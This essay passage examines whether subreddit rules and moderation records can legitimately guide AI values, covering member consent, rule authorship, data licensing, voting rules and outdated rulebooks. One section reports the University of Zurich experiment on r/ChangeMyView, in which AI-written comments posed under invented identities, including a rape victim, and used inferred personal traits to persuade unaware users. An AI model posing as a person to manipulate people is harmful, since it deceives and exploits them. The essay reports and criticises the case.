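Nearly everyone on a subreddit is there by choice, but mostly because of its subject, not its rules. When Weld and colleagues asked Reddit users to rank nine values by importance to their experience of a subreddit, quality of content usually came first, while community input into moderators' decisions was near the bottom. On r/RoastMe the subject and the rules are almost the same thing, so someone who hates insults has no reason to join. The two are separate on r/opensource, where people who joined to discuss open-source software didn't thereby agree to a later ban on AI projects.

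Members can leave a subreddit with one click, and often they lose nothing by doing so. But some subreddits, such as r/santamonica, are hard to replace. A resident who falls out with its moderators can start another, but it would begin with no members and no archive. David Hume raised this problem for governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor peasant who stays in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and stays there because the alternative is jumping into the sea. Members of a subreddit are never trapped that firmly, but those in a support group for a rare illness may have nowhere else to go.

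Departures also make a community look more content with its rules. Suppose 700 of a community's 1,000 members like a rule and 300 dislike it. If 200 of those 300 leave, support rises from 70 per cent to about 88 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Banning those 200 would have the same effect. Gerard and Volkova point out that a model trained on what remains will still affect those who left and those who read without posting.

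Many dissatisfied people seem to stay, though. Weld and colleagues found that people who had joined Reddit within the past year rated their communities more highly than people with at least five years on the site. The gap was 0.74 points for trustworthiness and 0.55 for quality, on an 11-point scale. If unhappy members reliably left, we would expect long-standing users to be happier. This is only a rough test, because the study measured time on Reddit rather than time in each community.

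### Do members know what they are accepting?

Anyone can read a subreddit's rules, but many users post without reading them. Koshy and colleagues cite a survey of Reddit users whose posts moderators had recently removed. Just under half said they had read the rules before posting, and 73 per cent had not suspected that moderators would remove the post.

Koshy and colleagues tested this knowledge on 798 people who had recently commented on r/ChangeMyView. They mixed its five rules for comments with five from other subreddits, such as a ban on medical advice, and asked which ones belonged to r/ChangeMyView. On average, participants picked each real rule 82 per cent of the time and each decoy 30 per cent of the time. Only 13 per cent got all ten right. Most of them evidently had a fair idea of the rules without knowing them exactly.

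Participants knew much less about enforcement. The researchers showed them comments that users had reported and asked what the moderators would do. For comments reported under Rule 1, which requires direct replies to challenge the post, participants predicted removal 39 per cent of the time, but moderators had removed 80 per cent. A developer who trained a model on the moderators' decisions would give it a stricter standard than the one members think they have accepted.

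### Who writes the rules?

Neither a government nor the membership as a whole wrote r/ChangeMyView's rules. The person who creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and can appoint others. Some moderators consult members through polls or discussion threads, but Weld and colleagues say moderators set rules "in almost all cases without any input" from anyone else. They contrast this with Wikipedia, which works mainly by consensus, and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network that holds elections.

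Their 2021 survey also compared moderators with other members of the same communities. The two groups differed most on what the researchers call democracy, meaning community input into moderators' decisions.

| Question about community input | Moderators | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| How much is there now? (11-point scale) | 5.57 | 6.51 |
| Should there be less (−1) or more (1)? | 0.15 | 0.35 |
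| Average rank among nine values (1 is most important) | 7.22 | 5.84 |

The second row shows that moderators on average want slightly more community input, and other members want a larger increase. Weld and colleagues describe this as moderators wanting their communities to be "56.7% less democratic", which makes moderators sound hostile to democracy. The 56.7 per cent is the gap between the two averages as a share of the members' figure. Members also ranked democracy in the lower half of the list, which suggests that few of them badly want a vote.

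The survey reached 2,151 subreddits, but the comparison is based on far fewer because only 404 received at least three responses, and the researchers required 15 for most analyses. These averages don't show how wide the gap is in any particular subreddit.

Moderators also ranked safety as more important than other members did, and wanted more strongly to improve it. A rulebook may therefore overstate how much the average member worries about harassment. This could be a good thing, because rules that followed the average member might give less protection to those who feel unsafe, who are often a minority. Members of the same community disagreed more about how safe it was than about how well it was doing on the other values, and Weld and colleagues think those who feel unsafe have probably had bad experiences.

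### Do members support rules they didn't write?

People on r/ChangeMyView mostly accept its rules, even though somebody else wrote them. Koshy and colleagues asked participants to rate their support for each rule from 1 to 5. Rules 1 and 4 averaged 4.5, and Rules 2 and 5 averaged 4.1. Rule 3, which forbids accusing others of bad faith, averaged only 3.5. This complicates using the rules to specify a chatbot's values, because Rule 3 is one of the few that would teach it something new.

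These ratings probably overstate support for the rules. Participants who had had more comments removed by moderators tended to support the rules less. The researchers invited only people who were still commenting, which excluded anyone with a permanent ban, and fewer than one in ten replied. Adjusting the results for differences in activity and past removals changed little, but it could not add the views of people who were never invited. The subreddit's moderators had also taken steps before the survey to bring their decisions closer to members' views, so support may be lower elsewhere.

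Members agreed with the moderators much less about particular comments. Participants said what they would do with each comment if they were a moderator. The estimated correlation between their answers and the moderators' real decisions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.45 for comments reported under Rule 4. It was lowest, at 0.15, for comments reported under Rule 1, which was one of the two most popular rules.

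Members disagreed with each other as well as with the moderators, so the moderators had hardly any shared opinion to follow and weren't necessarily ignoring the community. The researchers published the answers of pairs of participants who had judged the same comment. For comments reported under Rule 1, the two disagreed about removal in 47 per cent of pairs. Participants wanted to remove about 36 per cent of these comments overall, and if each had chosen that share at random, 46 per cent of pairs would have disagreed.

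Participants gave these answers before the researchers showed them the rules. A comment that only agrees with a post looks harmless to someone who isn't thinking about the subreddit's purpose. Once they could see the rules, participants said that a rule applied about as often as moderators had removed comments, but their choices of which comments broke the rules still didn't match the moderators' much more reliably. The rulebook therefore seems to contain something that a poll about individual comments would miss, since people endorse Rule 1 when they read it but few apply it unprompted.

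To gauge more broadly how members feel about their moderators, Leibmann and colleagues used a language model to find and classify 3.8 million public posts and comments about how communities are run. In the average community, 11 per cent were positive, 57 per cent neutral and 32 per cent negative. Across all communities combined, about 9 per cent were positive and 40 per cent negative, presumably because large communities contribute more of the total and complain more.

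Complaints are almost certainly over-represented in both sets of figures, so neither measures how many people approve of their moderators. People who are happy with their moderators rarely write about them, while someone who has just lost a post has an obvious reason to. Moderators can also remove criticism of themselves, which could bias the figures in the other direction. Leibmann and colleagues think this is highly unlikely to have distorted their results, because an earlier study found that less than 1 per cent of removed content was about governance. But discussion of governance is rare everywhere, so we can't infer from that figure what share of complaints moderators removed, which we would need to know to rule out the bias.

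### Would a fair procedure produce these rules?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) how anyone could choose principles for AI when people have different moral beliefs. He argues that developers should find a fair way to identify principles that people can endorse despite their differences. If developers instead built the moral theory they think is true into machines, they would impose their values on people who disagree.

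One approach he considers is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, with human rights as his main example. r/ChangeMyView does quite well on this test, since more than 70 per cent of participants rated four of its five comment rules at 4 or 5. We have no comparable figures for most subreddits.

Another test comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. For a subreddit, this means not knowing whether you will be a moderator, a regular, a newcomer or somebody facing a ban. Most people could then accept a rule against hostility. They would be less likely to accept r/opensource's exclusion of people who don't write in English, because they might be among those excluded. This test applies to what a rule requires, so a rule can pass it even if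 only one person wrote it.

Gabriel also considers combining people's views directly, for example by voting. Nearly all rulebooks fail by this standard because nobody counted the members' opinions, and public constitutions like the one Huang and colleagues produced are fairer in this respect.

Rulebooks can therefore have fair content even if the procedure that produced them was unfair. How much the procedure matters depends on where a developer uses the model. A model with r/ChangeMyView's values that is used only on r/ChangeMyView affects people who have at least chosen to be there. Putting the same values into a general chatbot affects millions of people who have never heard of the subreddit and had no say in its rules.

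Defenders of rulebooks can reply that moderators have spent years enforcing them and answering complaints, which a one-off survey can't match. Leibmann and colleagues found some evidence that members notice the effort. Across 6,645 cases, just after moderators added a rule, the positive share of talk about governance rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77. The effect faded after about six months. These changes are small, and the researchers couldn't tell why moderators added the rules, but the results fit the idea that moderators often respond to problems members care about.

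This reply is good but incomplete. Long use shows that a community can function under a rule, which no survey can show. It is weaker evidence that the rule is fair, because a rule can also survive by driving its opponents away. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had governed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed features shared by the systems that lasted, including that most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them. Most subreddits have years of practice but lack that feature. Their moderators could partly provide it by putting rule changes up for discussion before adopting them.

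### Permission to use a community's material

Even if a community's rules passed all these tests, its members would have agreed to live by the rules, but not necessarily to let a company train a model on them. For example, people who promise to be kind to each other in a support group haven't offered to help build a chatbot that might replace the group.

The need for permission depends on what the developer takes. A rulebook is a few sentences that moderators posted for anyone to read, so a developer who reads it seems unlikely to harm anyone. Members' posts are more sensitive because people wrote them for each other, sometimes about illness or abuse. The moderation record includes posts that their authors or the moderators no longer want anyone to see.

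On Reddit, the legal permission comes from the company. Users keep ownership of what they post, but the user agreement gives Reddit a broad licence that covers AI training and sharing the content with partners. Reddit agreed to license its data to Google in February 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI that May. Reddit didn't need any subreddit's approval, and the deals gave no share of the fees to the volunteers who wrote and enforced the rules.

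Reddit has sued companies that it says took its content without a licence. In its case against Anthropic, Reddit alleges that the company's bots scraped the site to train Claude. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the claims as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to Reddit's computer systems, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic disputes them. It moved the case to federal court in July 2025 and argued that the case was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to a California state court in March 2026.

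Her order decided only where the parties will argue the case. She wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but Rijo explains that such statements rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits as of late September. The decision still matters to developers because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims. In a similar case, Reddit accuses SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity of taking its posts from Google's search results. A Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss that case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026).

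Part of the Anthropic case concerns privacy promises that Reddit says it made to its users, so members have some stake in the result. But a win would strengthen Reddit's right to decide who may use the site's content and at what price. It would not help a subreddit that objected to a use Reddit had licensed.

### The undisclosed experiment on r/ChangeMyView

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months without members' knowledge or agreement, to test whether language models could change people's minds. The subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a male rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the target's age,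 gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the site's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers told the moderators about the study only after finishing it. They apologised for breaking the rule and argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators filed a complaint, Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

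The accounts had done well by the community's own standards, earning more than 100 deltas from members whose views they had changed. But members thought they were giving the deltas to real people, and many were angry when they learned that these people didn't exist. Approval is poor evidence of what people accept when they don't know what they are approving, and a developer who relied on it alone would have counted the project as a success.

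The moderators didn't object to every use of the subreddit for AI research. In their statement they contrasted the experiment with work by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView's discussions without involving the members. Koshy and colleagues, who had also studied the subreddit, first asked the moderators, explained their purpose, and let them inspect the software that would collect the data. They also discarded comments whose authors had since deleted them.

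### What would asking a community involve?

A developer would normally have to start with the moderators, who control the private logs and can pin announcements, but many will refuse. Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, and only r/ChangeMyView's agreed to everything, mostly because the others were uncomfortable sharing private moderation data. This probably helps explain why r/ChangeMyView appears in so much of this research. A developer who works only with willing communities will therefore end up with an unusual group of them.

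Moderators can give access to a log, but they can't speak for everyone whose posts are in it. Gerard and Volkova recommend that developers tell communities how they will use the data, let people comment and, where feasible, opt out, and consult sensitive communities such as mental health forums before deployment. People would need to know at least which material the developer wants, whether the resulting model will post in the community, who will make money from it, and whether they can change their minds.

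Asking members about each use separately would make sense, because they might welcome a model that sorts the moderators' queue but not one that joins the discussion. A vote seems a reasonable way to decide whether a developer may use the rules, because the rules already apply to everyone, but it is a worse way to decide about posts. If 80 per cent of a support group agree to share their conversations, the developer should still leave out the other 20 per cent's posts. This is difficult because the remaining posts may quote or discuss the missing ones.

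Reaching enough people would be hard in a small community. Koshy and colleagues sent 8,376 invitations, offering a one-in-100 chance of a $50 gift card, and received 798 complete responses. At that response rate, a subreddit with 200 regular members would produce about 19 responses. The developer could also pin a post to reach people who only read, and write directly to those whom moderators had banned. Banned users' answers would need careful reading, since some deserved their bans, but only they can say which rules drove them out.

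Members may also change their minds, so the developer has to decide in advance what to do if they withdraw permission. The developer can delete rules from a model's input the same day, but would have to retrain a model trained on them. A community that isn't sure about a project could reasonably let a developer put its rules in a model's input but not train on them.

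## What should a model do when communities' rules conflict?

A developer who gets permission from several communities will soon have rules that contradict each other. r/RoastMe invites insults that r/ChangeMyView removes, so no single reply can suit both. Conflicts between two communities are often easy to settle because each can keep its rules in its own space.

A community's rules can also conflict with the wider site's rules or with the law, for example if a subreddit's moderators allow threats that Reddit bans everywhere. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes a hierarchy for such cases. The company that supplies a model blocks anything very likely to be illegal. That company, or whoever builds an app with the model, can add further rules, and users can adjust whatever remains. Nobody can override a rule set at a higher level. If a subreddit's moderators ran the app, their rules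 would belong at the middle level, below the law but above a member's wishes.

That priority isn't always right, since members can have good reasons to disagree with their community. Someone in a support group that bans talk of calories might ask a chatbot to count their calories. In a shared thread, the chatbot should follow the group's rule because other members will read the answer, but the group has a much weaker claim in a private chat. Communities are also less united than their rules suggest. Lin and Wei estimate that, given four replies, members of a subreddit typically spread their approval about as evenly as if they had split it equally among three.

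The hardest conflicts are with outsiders, who never joined the community and can't escape its effects by leaving. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They don't think society can simply dismiss such claims, since environmental groups and many others also try to make outsiders follow their norms. But the usual defence of rulebooks, that members chose to accept them, doesn't apply to the couple.

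### Following the rules of the place

One difficult request shows how the possible policies differ. Suppose a user has eaten very little for weeks, is pleased with the results, and asks for help ignoring hunger. Members of a weight-loss forum might offer tips, a recovery group for people with eating disorders might remove such tips, and a medical forum might tell the user to see a doctor.

The most obvious policy is for a model to follow the rules of the community it is operating in. Leibo and colleagues support something close to this, pointing out that a mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but unacceptable from a technical support one, even if both run on the same model. For the request about hunger, this policy produces a good answer in the recovery group but a dangerous one on a forum whose members encourage each other to starve.

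The policy also requires a model to know the local norms, many of which are unwritten. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models can work out such norms by watching. They put a newcomer model into a group of models discussing hard exam questions. The others followed a meaningless rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and answered "No response." to anyone who broke it. A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet.

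Newcomers did much better with an added component that inferred the rule and edited their messages, but they also copied other members' personal habits. In one case, the rule required a particular symbol, and the component inferred that every response also needed the word "velmish", which was only a habit. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models mostly kept copying, and the best of them lost more than half its accuracy.

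These rules were deliberately arbitrary, so a model couldn't guess them from common sense, as it often could with real ones. A written rulebook would also have made the task far easier. The result matters most for unwritten norms. A model in a recovery group might learn one member's habit of posting their weight along with the norms the group enforces.

A general assistant in a private chat outside any community has no local rules to follow. Leibo and colleagues say that designers who can't tell whether a user is in a quiet library or a busy casino have to choose a default bland enough for the stricter setting.

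A developer could give such an assistant only the macro norms, which nearly all communities enforce. These would rule out racist abuse everywhere, but they don't cover dangerous advice about food and so wouldn't help with the request about hunger. They would also leave out everything distinctive about r/RoastMe or r/ChangeMyView. And a norm can be widespread for a poor reason, such as moderators' interest in banning insults to themselves.

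### Counting votes across communities

Another option is to ask every community and combine the votes. Group-aware consensus, which Huang and colleagues used with two groups, multiplies the groups' levels of support together, so it works badly with many groups. A principle with 90 per cent support in each of two groups scores 0.81, above the cut-off of 0.723 in their experiment. With 90 per cent support in each of ten communities, it scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. All ten would need almost 97 per cent support to reach the cut-off. Across the 5,225 communities that Leibmann and colleagues studied, each would need 99.994 per cent.

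The geometric mean corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of communities. The old cut-off of 0.723 for two groups then becomes √0.723, or 0.85, for any number of communities. A stricter alternative is to use the minimum, the support in the community that likes the principle least.

| Support for a principle | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Plain average |
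|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in each of two communities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% in each of ten | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% in nine, 10% in one | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 95% in 99, 10% in one | 0.0006 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

If the same communities vote on every principle, the product and the geometric mean rank the principles in the same order. The choice between them matters only when a developer uses a fixed cut-off or when the number of communities voting varies between principles.

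With a cut-off of 0.85, the geometric mean rejects a principle that one community in ten strongly opposes, while a plain average accepts it. But if only one community in 100 opposes the principle, the geometric mean accepts it too. The minimum still protects the opponents, but it gives every community a veto. The minimum is also very sensitive to chance. If 90 per cent of members support a principle in each of 1,000 communities, and a developer asks 20 people in each, there is about a 91 per cent chance that at least one sample will show support of 65 per cent or less.

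Communities also differ in size. Suppose a principle has the support of 90 per cent of a community of a million people and 10 per cent of a community of 1,000. If the two communities count equally, the geometric mean of their support is 0.30. Weighting them by membership gives 0.90, almost the same as leaving out the small community. Weighting them by the square root of membership gives 0.84.

Giving every community an equal vote has serious drawbacks. Someone who belongs to ten communities gets ten votes, and anyone can create a new subreddit to get another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar risk in internet votes, where one person can take part under several accounts. Mastodon servers with copied rules would cause the same distortion without any dishonesty. Models are also worse at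 predicting what small communities prefer, so a developer who relied on predicted votes would give the worst estimates as much influence as the best.

However, if communities are weighted only by size, people with a rare illness could be outvoted on a question about that illness. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes depart from one person, one vote, for instance to give experienced evaluators more weight. It seems reasonable to also give more weight to people whom a decision affects unusually strongly, and otherwise to count people equally, whichever communities they belong to.

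### The voting rule can decide the result

Even with agreed weights, the outcome can depend on how a developer counts the votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. In the version adapted here, the voters are imaginary communities, and the options are replies to the user who wants to ignore hunger: refuse, give tips with a warning, or ask about the user's health first.

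| Communities | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refuse | Tips | Ask |
| 4 | Refuse | Ask | Tips |
| 9 | Tips | Ask | Refuse |
| 4 | Ask | Refuse | Tips |
| 2 | Ask | Tips | Refuse |

A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Asking wins with 25 points, against 24 for tips and 20 for refusing. An instant runoff eliminates asking, which has the fewest first choices, and refusing then beats tips by 12 to 11. In pairwise comparisons, refusing beats tips by 12 to 11, tips beat asking by 13 to 10, and asking beats refusing by 15 to 8, so each option loses to one other. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these results, and tips win.

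The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem has no perfect solution. He required a method to produce a consistent ranking from any set of votes, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank any two options without considering how voters rank a third. With three or more options, the only method that meets all these conditions is to let one voter decide the ranking.

Developers who use ordinary preference tuning have therefore already chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the standard formula for scoring answers ranks them in the same order as a Borda count. A Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. In the example, it would favor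 asking about the user's health, which is probably the best of the three replies. On r/RoastMe, where users ask for harsh insults, it might favor one too mild to bother anyone.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that randomises when majorities form a cycle, so that no option always wins. In the example, the model would refuse 27 per cent of the time, give tips 64 per cent and ask 9 per cent. Chance shouldn't decide whether a person who is starving gets coached, though it might be a fair way to divide up film recommendations.

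Communities could also exaggerate. Suppose three of them rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. The first can pull the average down to 4 by reporting a 0. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, the same exaggeration doesn't change the median, which is 6.

### Showing the range of views

A general assistant could describe what different communities think instead of siding with one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that select several answers, which a model could then list. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a model should state the limits of any view it expresses, point out tensions between the user's view and other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason, not because the user keeps insisting.

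Listing the typical answers suits many questions on which communities disagree, such as whether it's all right to joke about a stranger's haircut, but it works badly for the request about hunger. A list of three typical answers could include a set of tips, and a user who wants to eat less will know to read that one. Leaving out the tips means deciding that they aren't a reasonable view, which is the decision the list was supposed to avoid. The advice about insistence is still useful, because the user may well ask again.

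Some decisions can't reflect every view. For example, a moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's constitution and shared safety policies.

### Why ordinary data misses the variety

Models may be much less varied than people, which would limit the range of views they can show. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four answers. Three were selected to cover a scale of values, with one at each end and one balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3.

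The researchers focused on two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell at the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

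People probably vary less than the survey suggests. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, each person's score on a scale came from about seven choices, so even people with identical values would have scored somewhat differently. But chance wouldn't put all 21 models in the same corner. The models are at least a year old, and the pattern was weaker in the other languages tested.

This sameness is a problem for preference tuning because models usually write the answers that people compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user writing "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, but they can't show that preference if all the candidates are secular. Only 15 per cent of sets of four ordinary answers included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. Sampling words more randomly didn't reliably make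 the values more varied.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Models trained on such answers towards a particular set of values beat the original models in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the figure was close to half. The same language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that models could learn the values, but not that people would like the trained models.

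Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so developers can see how opinions divide.

Countries are far broader than subreddits, but in both cases developers can learn a group's preferences from rankings only if the candidates include the kinds of responses the group might prefer. If a developer asks r/RoastMe's members to rank four polite drafts, the developer will learn almost nothing about what the community enjoys.

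### Communities whose norms do harm

Better data doesn't help when a community's preferences are harmful. Gerard and Volkova used about 9.2 million Reddit posts, 1.6 million forum posts and 43,000 Twitter posts from eating disorder communities. They treated upvotes, replies and retweets as signs of acceptance, and worked with clinicians to prepare the data. DGRO favours responses that resemble accepted replies, so it can't distinguish comfort from encouragement to starve if members accept both.

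Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method "reproduces existing norms, including harmful or exclusionary ones", and that any correction has to come from other steps, such as filtering the data or checking the model's answers. They also advise against using it across a whole platform, where it could entrench the norms of dominant groups.

Filtering may not be enough if most accepted replies on a forum encourage restriction. If a developer removes every draft that does so, the remaining drafts will be unlike anything the forum has accepted, and DGRO would rank them almost at random. For a forum like that, it would be better to have clinicians and people in recovery write the examples, or not to build the model.

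Ignoring these communities also causes problems. Gerard and Volkova cite earlier findings that general-purpose models often write replies that members find inauthentic or harmful. A model that refused to discuss food at all would be useless to someone in recovery.

Norms that harm outsiders are even harder for a community to correct from within. Every member might want a model to help them harass a neighbouring group. Votes, density scores and a perfectly consistent moderation record would all support this, because none of them reflects the views of the people being harassed.

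### Who should set a floor?

Cases like these are the main argument for a floor, a short list of things a model won't do whatever a community's rules allow. Outsiders can't protect themselves by leaving, and someone who is ill may sincerely want help with something that could kill them. A majority of members can't consent to that risk for the rest.

The main objection is that whoever sets the floor brings back a single standard for everyone. Leibo and colleagues use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed norms of a particular culture, and "thin" principles, which are supposed to apply everywhere. They argue that attempts to give AI thin principles always bring in the thick morality of the people who write them. For example, a developer and a religious community that fasts may both accept the principle "Don't help people harm themselves" but disagree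 about whether a long fast is harm.

Relying on the law would take some of this power away from developers, but laws differ between countries, and encouraging an adult to eat less may be legal in all of them. *Personalisation within bounds* puts clearly illegal material in its top level and leaves open how companies should set their other limits. The developer would still have to decide about the eating disorder forum.

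The objection is a good reason to keep the floor low, but not to remove it. Leibo and colleagues themselves reject "anything goes" and want communities to customise models within wider social limits. Removing the floor also wouldn't make a model neutral, since the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested already leaned the same way on questions as ordinary as travel advice.

A floor also restricts the model more than the community. If a chatbot refuses to coach someone through a dangerous fast, members can still discuss fasting with each other. But if the same model moderates their forum, the floor can restrict that discussion too, so a floor for moderation tools should forbid less than one for chatbots. Precise wording also helps keep a floor narrow. A rule against helping someone who shows signs of an eating disorder to eat less would not affect most religious fasting, while a rule against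 "unhealthy advice" could cover almost anything.

Neither the minimum nor group-aware consensus should decide what goes into the floor, because either would let a community that encourages starvation veto the rule against it. A veto is better suited to proposals that would impose a new value on everyone. To choose protections against serious harm, a developer would do better to consult widely, including outsiders and former members, and publish the list with its reasons for each item. Leibo and colleagues would also divide authority among users, app makers, platforms and regulators, so that no single company controls everything.

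This would reduce the model supplier's power without removing it, since the supplier's limits apply to every app and community that uses the model. But communities can avoid those limits altogether. As *Personalisation within bounds* points out, anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model, and a group determined to have a chatbot without them could build its own.

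## How quickly do a community's rules and values go out of date?

A community that builds its own model still has to keep it current. Members' values, the written rules and the model can change at different times. Suppose members of an art forum get tired of AI-generated pictures in January. The moderators ban them in June, and a developer retrains the forum's model the following March. The rules were five months behind the members, and the model was fourteen months behind. The developer could have shortened only the nine months between the ban and the retraining.

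Rules can also change when values don't. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg found in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) that after Reddit banned a series of subreddits in June 2020, other subreddits became less likely to copy each other's rules on hate speech and harassment. They explain that moderators had less need for such rules once Reddit was enforcing its own. A developer who read only the rulebooks might wrongly conclude that members had stopped caring about hate speech.

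### How often do moderators change the rules?

Leibmann and colleagues dated rule changes by comparing archived copies of each subreddit's rules, taken at most once a week. If a copy from 1 March lacks a rule and the next copy, from 20 March, includes it, the moderators added it between those dates. The public version of their data, *Rule Taxonomy and Timelines*, covers April 2018 to June 2024 and gives both dates for each change.

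On average, 378 days passed between changes to a subreddit's rules. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance that a rulebook stayed the same for t days would be e^(−t/378), or about 38 per cent for one year and 14 per cent for two. A developer who copied a rulebook two years ago has therefore probably missed a change, though perhaps only a reworded sentence. Real changes are less evenly spread. For example, Van Koevering and colleagues found a wave of new rulebooks around Reddit's redesign in May 2018.

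Communities also change their rules more at some stages than others. Reddy (2023), in *Studying rule trajectories in reddit communities*, grouped subreddits by the year they began. In every group, at least half of the first rules appeared within a year. These were most often about civility, and bans on particular kinds of content followed over time. In most groups, moderators added fewer new rules as their subreddits aged, but edits to existing rules did not clearly decline. *Rule Development in Online Communities Amidst Growth and Generative AI*, which followed more than 5,000 subreddits for a year, found that rule changes were more closely related to a community's growth rate than to its size. A small subreddit that is growing quickly may therefore need checking more often than a large, settled one.

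Van Koevering and colleagues looked at which rules change most, using archived pages from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. For each type of rule, they divided the number of changes by the number of times a rule of that type appeared in the archive.

| Type of rule | Changes per appearance |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | 1.08 |
| Political arguments | 0.88 |
| Hate speech | 0.82 |
| Formatting | 0.74 |
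| Harassment and civility | 0.70 |
| Off-topic and low-effort posts | 0.70 |

The researchers conclude that communities struggle less with what to regulate than with how to enforce it. The ranking is plausible, but most of the differences are small. They call these changes month-to-month, which can't be right for most subreddits. They had 10,183 archived pages, or four to five per subreddit over twelve years, so successive copies must often be many months apart. The language model that sorted the rules agreed with the majority of human labellers only 67 per cent of the time, so a slight rewording could move a rule to another type and count as a change.

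Larger changes were also common, and the researchers found 2,691 cases, about a third of all successive pairs of archived copies, in which the mix of rule types changed by at least half. By their count, subreddits moved to a heavier set of rules 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times, so they overstate the general trend towards heavier regulation when they call it "irreversible". A developer therefore has to watch for repealed rules as well as new ones.

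### Rules about AI-generated content

Rules about AI have spread unusually fast. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) collected the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024.

| Subreddits with | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rules | 66,505 (29.2%) | 71,862 (31.6%) |
| A rule about AI | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| A rule about AI, among the largest 1% | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

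The number of subreddits with a rule about AI more than doubled in 16 months, while the number with any rules grew by 8 per cent. The later count is two years old, and the r/opensource ban of October 2026 suggests moderators are still adding such rules.

Of the 4,458 AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues examined, 55 per cent banned AI outright, 24 per cent banned it partially and 18 per cent required people to disclose their use of it. Some communities have rules that favour AI instead. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated pictures, and r/aiArt forbids members to question whether an image came from an AI tool.

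Training data made from 2021 rulebooks would include none of these rules, but the values behind many of them are older than the technology. The moderators of a subreddit for photographs that accidentally look like scenes from Wes Anderson's films now specify that "they must be real photos". A picture generated to look like a Wes Anderson film isn't an accident, so it would have missed the point of the subreddit in 2015 too. The most common concerns in the AI rules were quality and authenticity, and Reddit users already put quality first when Weld and colleagues surveyed them in 2021. A model that had learned the reasons for a community's older rules, and not just their wording, might have predicted the community's position on AI.

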